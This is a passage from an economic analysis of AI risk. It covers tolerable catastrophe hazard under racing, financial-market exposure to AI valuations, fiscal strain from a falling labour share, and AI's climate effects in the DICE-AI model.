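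*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that three quarters of the hazard comes in the second half of the progress towards the most capable AI, so each further step is nine times as hazardous at the end as at the start. If that is right, early safety research can still protect people from most of the danger, provided its lessons apply to later models.

### Who decides, and for whom

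These models calculate the risk that an imaginary planner deciding for everyone would accept. The blogger harsimony, who modified Jones's model, calls a collective decision about AI "a big if". In practice, a company that stops may only hand the lead to a rival. If rivals would create a 4 percent risk anyway and one more competitor raises it to 5 percent, that competitor may weigh its gains against only the extra percentage point. If all of them reason this way, together they can create a risk that none of them would have chosen for the world. The planner's answer is still useful as a standard for regulation or an international agreement, but it does not predict what companies will do.

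People would also disagree about how much risk to accept. With a curvature of 2 and growth of 10 percent, someone who consumes half the US average would accept a hazard of up to 4 percent a year, while someone who consumes twice the average would accept less than 0.8 percent. Growiec and Prettner add that the decision may be left to a few political leaders and executives who seem unusually willing to take risks.

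Extinction would prevent the lives of all future people, yet giving them more weight can either lower or raise the tolerable risk. In Jones's second model, it lowers the tolerable risk for infinite consumption from 7.1 to 3.1 percent with a curvature of 2. But if AI also doubles life expectancy, the same change raises the tolerable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because the longer lives of all later generations then count almost fully.

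The 91 percent figure is sensitive to even a small continuing risk from AI. It depends on the effective discount rate falling from 0.55 percent a year without AI to 0.05 percent with it, which makes the future with AI about 11 times as valuable. If AI also brought a continuing extinction risk of 0.5 percent a year, the two rates would be equal and the benefit of longer lives would disappear.

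## Growth scenarios in financial, fiscal and climate risk assessment

AI can cause large losses even if every system works as intended and stays under control. Investors have already paid for AI growth that may never happen. If it does, wages may make up a smaller share of the income that governments tax, and a larger economy may emit more carbon dioxide.

### When growth disappoints investors

A share entitles its owner to part of a company's future profits, so its price depends on growth that has not happened yet. If payouts to shareholders grow at a steady rate, the standard formula is

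price = next year's payout ÷ (required return − growth rate).

Suppose a company will pay a dividend of $1 a share next year and investors require a return of 8 percent. If they expect dividends to grow 6 percent a year, the share is worth $50. If they lower that expectation to 5 percent, it is worth $33, a third less, although the company's current earnings have not changed. If higher interest rates also raise the required return to 9 percent, the price falls to $25.

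According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026), AI companies make up about half the value of the S&P 500 index of large US companies, up from a quarter in 2022. AI GDP was only about 0.8 percent of US GDP in 2025, so a risk model that measured exposure by AI's share of output would miss most of what investors could lose. Share prices can also fall while AI makes the economy much richer. If AI companies compete so hard that their customers get most of the benefit, output grows but the profits that shareholders expected do not appear.

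The research institute of the reinsurer Swiss Re estimates that a sustained 20 percent fall in share prices relative to profits could erase at least $10 trillion of US household wealth and cut US demand by 1 to 2 percentage points. Gallin (2026) applies the 20 percent fall to the whole S&P 500, while Global Reinsurance applies it to "heavily AI-driven equities". Gallin's version fits the $10 trillion figure better, because a 20 percent fall would erase that much only if households owned $50 trillion of shares. Shares are about a third of household wealth, so total wealth would be $150 trillion, which is roughly right for all US households. A 20 percent fall in AI companies alone would probably erase about half as much.

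In a $30 trillion economy, 1 to 2 percentage points of demand is $300–600 billion, so the estimate implies that households spend 3 to 6 cents less for each dollar of wealth they lose. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warns that spending could fall more sharply than in past crashes. Fortune (2026) reports that households' shareholdings have more than doubled relative to income since 2010. Swiss Re Institute considers a sudden crash less likely than a gradual repricing as markets sort AI's winners from its losers (*AI adoption is reshaping the risk landscape*, 2026).

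Central banks and the IMF have modelled larger shocks that also affect borrowing and investment.

| Scenario | Shock | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss Re, January 2026 | Valuations fall 20% and stay there | US demand down 1–2 points |
| IMF, October 2025 | Moderate fall in AI shares, tighter credit | World growth down 0.4% |
| Bank of England, July 2026 | US shares fall 45% over six quarters, companies pay 3.5 points more to borrow, the dollar weakens | UK GDP down 2.2 points |
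| IMF, October 2026 | AI investment drops sharply and asset prices fall steeply | World GDP down 1.1% and US GDP down 1.8% by 2028 |

The Bank of England's scenario shows how the damage can reach a country with few AI companies of its own. Higher borrowing costs for companies account for about half of the fall in UK GDP, or 1.1 percentage points, and falling share prices for another 0.8. UK banks have already passed stress tests with worse economic conditions. But government bond markets keep working in the scenario, and the Bank warns that the consequences could be more serious if those markets came under pressure.

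The October 2025 result comes from the IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026), which also estimates that AI could raise world output by 0.3 percent in 2026 if productivity gains begin. *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026) reports the later scenario, in which disappointment over either productivity or profits can start the fall. Geo News' *Leaders weigh 'huge benefit', risks of AI for global economy* (2026) gives a loss of only 0.4 percent by 2028 from a decline in AI investment. That figure may leave out the fall in asset prices. If so, most of the damage would come from financial markets rather than cancelled data centres.

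If US GDP stayed 1.8 percent below its baseline for five years, the country would lose about $2.7 trillion. That is close to the $3 trillion loss that seemed implausible for an AI disaster if the economy uses as little AI as it does today. A financial shock can cost that much because people who have never used AI also spend less when their savings shrink or their employer cannot borrow.

AI companies' growing debts make such a shock more likely to spread. Between December 2025 and July 2026, analysts raised their forecasts of what the five largest data-centre companies will invest in 2028 from under $600 billion to over $1 trillion. The companies cannot pay for all of this from their own income. Much of their debt runs for more than ten years, but data centres may become outdated sooner if they cannot support newer chips. Some of the sector's revenue is also circular. If a chipmaker invests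 $10 billion in an AI company that spends the money on its chips, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything.

The Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and concludes that stress in one market is increasingly likely to spread to others. Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, report that the largest data-centre companies will issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026. World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫* reports that these companies owe over $4 trillion, including off-balance-sheet commitments such as leases and guarantees.

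In one week of November, companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in value, then recovered some of it. Hedge funds that cut their borrowing made the swings larger, but other markets were hardly affected. The episode is mildly reassuring about short falls in share prices, but it is weaker evidence about the sustained fall in Swiss Re's estimate, because households have little reason to change their spending over a loss that lasts a few days.

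All these losses depend on how far and how fast investors change their expectations. AI's present share of output hardly matters. Total growth matters only relative to the growth investors have already priced in, so growth of 3 percent would disappoint them if they had priced in 5 percent.

### Public debt and the tax on wages

Governments also depend on expected growth, because it affects how easily they can carry their debts. The ratio of public debt to GDP changes each year according to

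new ratio = old ratio × (1 + interest rate) ÷ (1 + growth rate) − budget surplus before interest, as a share of GDP.

If a country's debt equals its GDP, its interest rate is 4 percent and its budget balances before interest, its debt ratio stays at 100 percent when GDP also grows 4 percent a year in cash terms. After ten years of 5 percent growth the ratio would be 91 percent, and after ten years of 3 percent growth it would be 110 percent. The Bank of England's July report finds that markets currently expect AI to improve growth enough to help governments carry their debts. If investors lose that confidence, they may demand higher interest from the most indebted countries, which would raise those countries' debt ratios. Successful AI could also push up interest rates, since building data centres takes a lot of capital. If growth and interest rates both rise by 1 percentage point, the debt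 ratio barely changes.

Faster growth may also bring in less tax than governments expect. Most rich countries tax wages more heavily than income from capital, so revenue falls relative to GDP when income shifts from workers to owners of capital. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent.

A hypothetical government taxes labour income at 30 percent and capital income at 15 percent. Without AI, GDP is 100. Workers earn 60 and pay 18 in tax, while capital owners earn 40 and pay 6, so tax revenue is 24. With AI, GDP is 132. Workers earn 59.4 and pay 17.8, while owners earn 72.6 and pay 10.9. Revenue rises 20 percent to 28.7 but falls from 24 to 21.8 percent of GDP.

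The tax rate on capital income makes a large difference. The next table shows revenue in the same units, with the wage tax still at 30 percent.

| Tax on capital income | Revenue without AI | Revenue with AI | Revenue with AI, share of GDP | Output gain needed to stop revenue falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20.0 | 21.5 | 16.3% | 23% |
| 15% | 24.0 | 28.7 | 21.8% | 10% |
| 30% | 30.0 | 39.6 | 30.0% | None |

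The last column shows that a falling labour share is most dangerous when GDP grows little. If AI took over enough work to lower labour's share to 45 percent but raised GDP by only 5 percent, a government that taxed capital income at 15 percent would collect about 5 percent less revenue. It would also probably have more unemployed people to support. In the extreme scenario, revenue grows and the government can still pay for everything it did before.

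Some spending rises with incomes, and if total spending keeps pace with GDP, the budget balance is lower by 2.25 percent of GDP each year. A government whose debt equals its GDP would then need growth to exceed its interest rate by more than 2 points to keep the debt ratio steady. Growth of 15 percent would be enough, but in the model such growth is temporary, while the lower labour share remains. Raising the tax on capital income from 15 to about 19 percent would restore revenue to 24 percent of GDP.

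Pension systems that rely on wage taxes have a harder problem. A 12 percent tax on wages would raise 7.2 without AI and 7.1 with it. Average wages rise by about 10 percent in the extreme scenario because fewer people work. If pensions rise with average wages, the pension bill increases from 7.2 to 7.9, leaving a shortfall of 0.8.

This calculation probably overstates revenue. Taxes on earnings are usually progressive, and the extreme scenario moves pay from cognitive workers, who tend to earn more, to everyone else. Companies can also shift profits abroad more easily than workers can relocate. If owners reported half of the additional capital income in another country, revenue would rise by 9 percent instead of 20. But the calculation also leaves out taxes on consumption, which would bring in more as owners spent their gains.

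Revenue as a share of GDP depends on how income is divided between labour and capital. Estimating it does not require AI's own share of income, because a law firm's extra profit is taxed the same whether or not it comes from using AI. For a given revenue share, total growth determines how much money the government collects. The speed of change matters because governments usually take years to reform taxes, and in the extreme scenario labour's share of income falls by a quarter in about four years.

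### How DICE-AI adds AI to a climate model

Economists have long used the DICE model to estimate what climate change costs and how much to spend on preventing it. In the model, production causes emissions, emissions raise the temperature, and warming destroys part of output. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds an AI sector with its own workers and equipment. As in GATE, an imaginary planner decides how much to invest in AI.

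AI output raises productivity growth, though less and less as ideas get harder to find. It also raises capital's share of income, which represents automation. Emissions before any climate policy are

E = (1 − Ω) × (σ × K + σ_AI × K_AI),

where K is ordinary capital, K_AI is AI capital, and each σ is the carbon dioxide emitted per dollar of that capital. Ω is the fraction of emissions that AI applications prevent, for example by running factories or power grids more efficiently. The AI sector starts with about $950 billion of capital that emits 0.23 kilograms per dollar, or 220 million tonnes a year.

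Climate damage has the same three components as a catastrophe model. Warming is the hazard, output is the economic exposure, and the fraction of output that warming destroys is the vulnerability. AI increases warming and output but reduces vulnerability by improving weather forecasts, flood warnings and other protection. In the model, damage at 3°C of warming is 3.12 percent of output without this help and 1.81 percent if AI achieves all it can. At that level of warming, an economy 72 percent larger with the best protection would lose as much money as the original economy without it.

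Ye and colleagues compare a world without AI with two growth paths. AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did on the slower path, and about as much as an industrial revolution on the faster one. The table covers a scenario in which climate policy stays weak, with a carbon price that rises from $6 a tonne in 2020 to only about $43 by 2100.

| Result with weak climate policy | No AI | Slower path | Faster path |
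|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in GDP per person, 2100 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Emissions in 2100, billion tonnes | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Warming by 2100 | 3.4°C | 3.5°C | 4.2°C |
| Gain from AI before climate losses | – | 7.6% | 87.2% |
| Climate loss | – | 1.6% | 23.2% |
| Fraction of the gain lost | – | 21% | 27% |

The gains and losses are expressed as equivalent permanent changes in consumption, so a loss of 1.6 percent is as bad as consuming 1.6 percent less every year.

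The fractions in the last row overstate AI's part in the damage. Ye and colleagues appear to measure the loss against a world that has AI but warms by only 2.6°C by 2100, as it would without AI and under the best climate policy. The slower path reaches 3.5°C, so the calculation attributes 0.9°C of warming to AI, but weak policy would cause 0.8°C of that even without AI. The result under the best policy is a fairer measure of AI's own climate damage. There, climate losses offset only 3.6 percent of the gain on the slower path and 1.1 percent on the faster one.

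The damage estimates are also very uncertain. With weak policy, climate losses on the slower path offset 5 percent of the gain under the milder of two alternative estimates and 106 percent under the more severe one. In the more severe case, people would be worse off than in a world with no AI and good climate policy.

Climate policy increases AI investment in this model. On the faster path, the planner invests 5.1 percent of output in AI in 2100 if policy is weak and 12.7 percent if governments limit warming to 2°C, because AI investment yields more in an economy with less climate damage. This result assumes that cutting emissions remains affordable in a much larger economy.

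Both the size of the AI sector and total growth affect emissions. On the slower path, growth in the wider economy adds 12.8 billion tonnes to emissions in 2100, and computing adds 9.9 billion. On the faster path, wider growth adds 21.2 billion tonnes, and computing adds 40.4 billion, about as much as the whole world emits today. The relevant measure of the AI sector's size is its share of capital, weighted by how much carbon that capital emits. Its share of output is a poor substitute, because a data centre running on coal and one running on nuclear power can have the same sales.

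The computing figure is probably the least reliable. DICE-AI has no separate energy sector, and it assumes in advance how quickly emissions per dollar of AI equipment fall. Ye and colleagues find that, on the faster path, this assumption affects warming more than AI's ability to prevent emissions does.

### Whether AI could cut emissions faster than it adds to them

AI may help to design better batteries, balance power grids and reduce waste. O'Neill and colleagues cite a review in which over 80 percent of studies described AI's environmental effects as positive. They object that most of those studies cover particular applications and leave out AI's effect on the economy as a whole.

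DICE-AI counts both the emissions AI adds and those it prevents. Ye and colleagues assume that AI applications prevent 3 billion tonnes of emissions in 2035 at no extra cost, midway between two published estimates. Their figures imply that by 2100 AI prevents about 8 billion tonnes on the slower path and 12 billion on the faster one, but adds 23 and 62 billion tonnes. For AI to cause no net emissions, it would have to lower emissions per dollar of output by about 28 percent on the slower path and 90 percent on the faster one. The smaller cut seems possible, but the larger would be like reducing Pakistan's emissions per dollar of output to Sweden's level.

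O'Neill and colleagues treat the objection differently, because their five paths for GDP per person do not include emissions or resource use. They argue from experience that it has been hard for economies to grow without doing more environmental damage. They also expect a rebound effect, in which the owners of a more efficient factory produce more instead of simply using fewer resources. In their view, explosive growth would outweigh any gains in efficiency.

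Fast enough economic growth can cancel out a cut in emissions per dollar of output, because total emissions are output multiplied by emissions per dollar. Output growth of 39 percent cancels a 28 percent cut, and a tenfold increase in output cancels a 90 percent cut. Output takes 57 years to grow tenfold at 4.1 percent a year, but less than nine years at 30 percent.

| Yearly growth of output | Yearly fall in emissions per dollar needed to keep emissions constant |
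|---|---|
| 2% | 2% |
| 4.1% | 4% |
| 15% | 13% |
| 30% | 23% |

Ye and colleagues calculate that Sweden, which has an effective carbon tax, took 26 years to achieve a fall comparable to the 90 percent, or roughly 8 percent a year. At that pace, emissions could stay constant while the economy grew by up to about 9 percent a year. Keeping them constant with explosive growth of 30 percent a year would require a pace nearly three times as fast, but power stations and steelworks normally last for decades. AI that could run an economy growing that quickly might also replace them far sooner, but neither study models this. Even the faster path in DICE-AI, at 4.1 percent, is far below explosive growth.

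The two studies also recommend different policies. Ye and colleagues favour a carbon tax and expect growth to continue under it, while O'Neill and colleagues want fixed limits on resource use and an economy that no longer aims for growth. DICE-AI cannot settle this disagreement because it covers only the climate, whereas O'Neill and colleagues are concerned with nine planetary limits, seven of which they say humanity has already exceeded. An economy that ran entirely on clean energy could still clear forests and use up fresh water.
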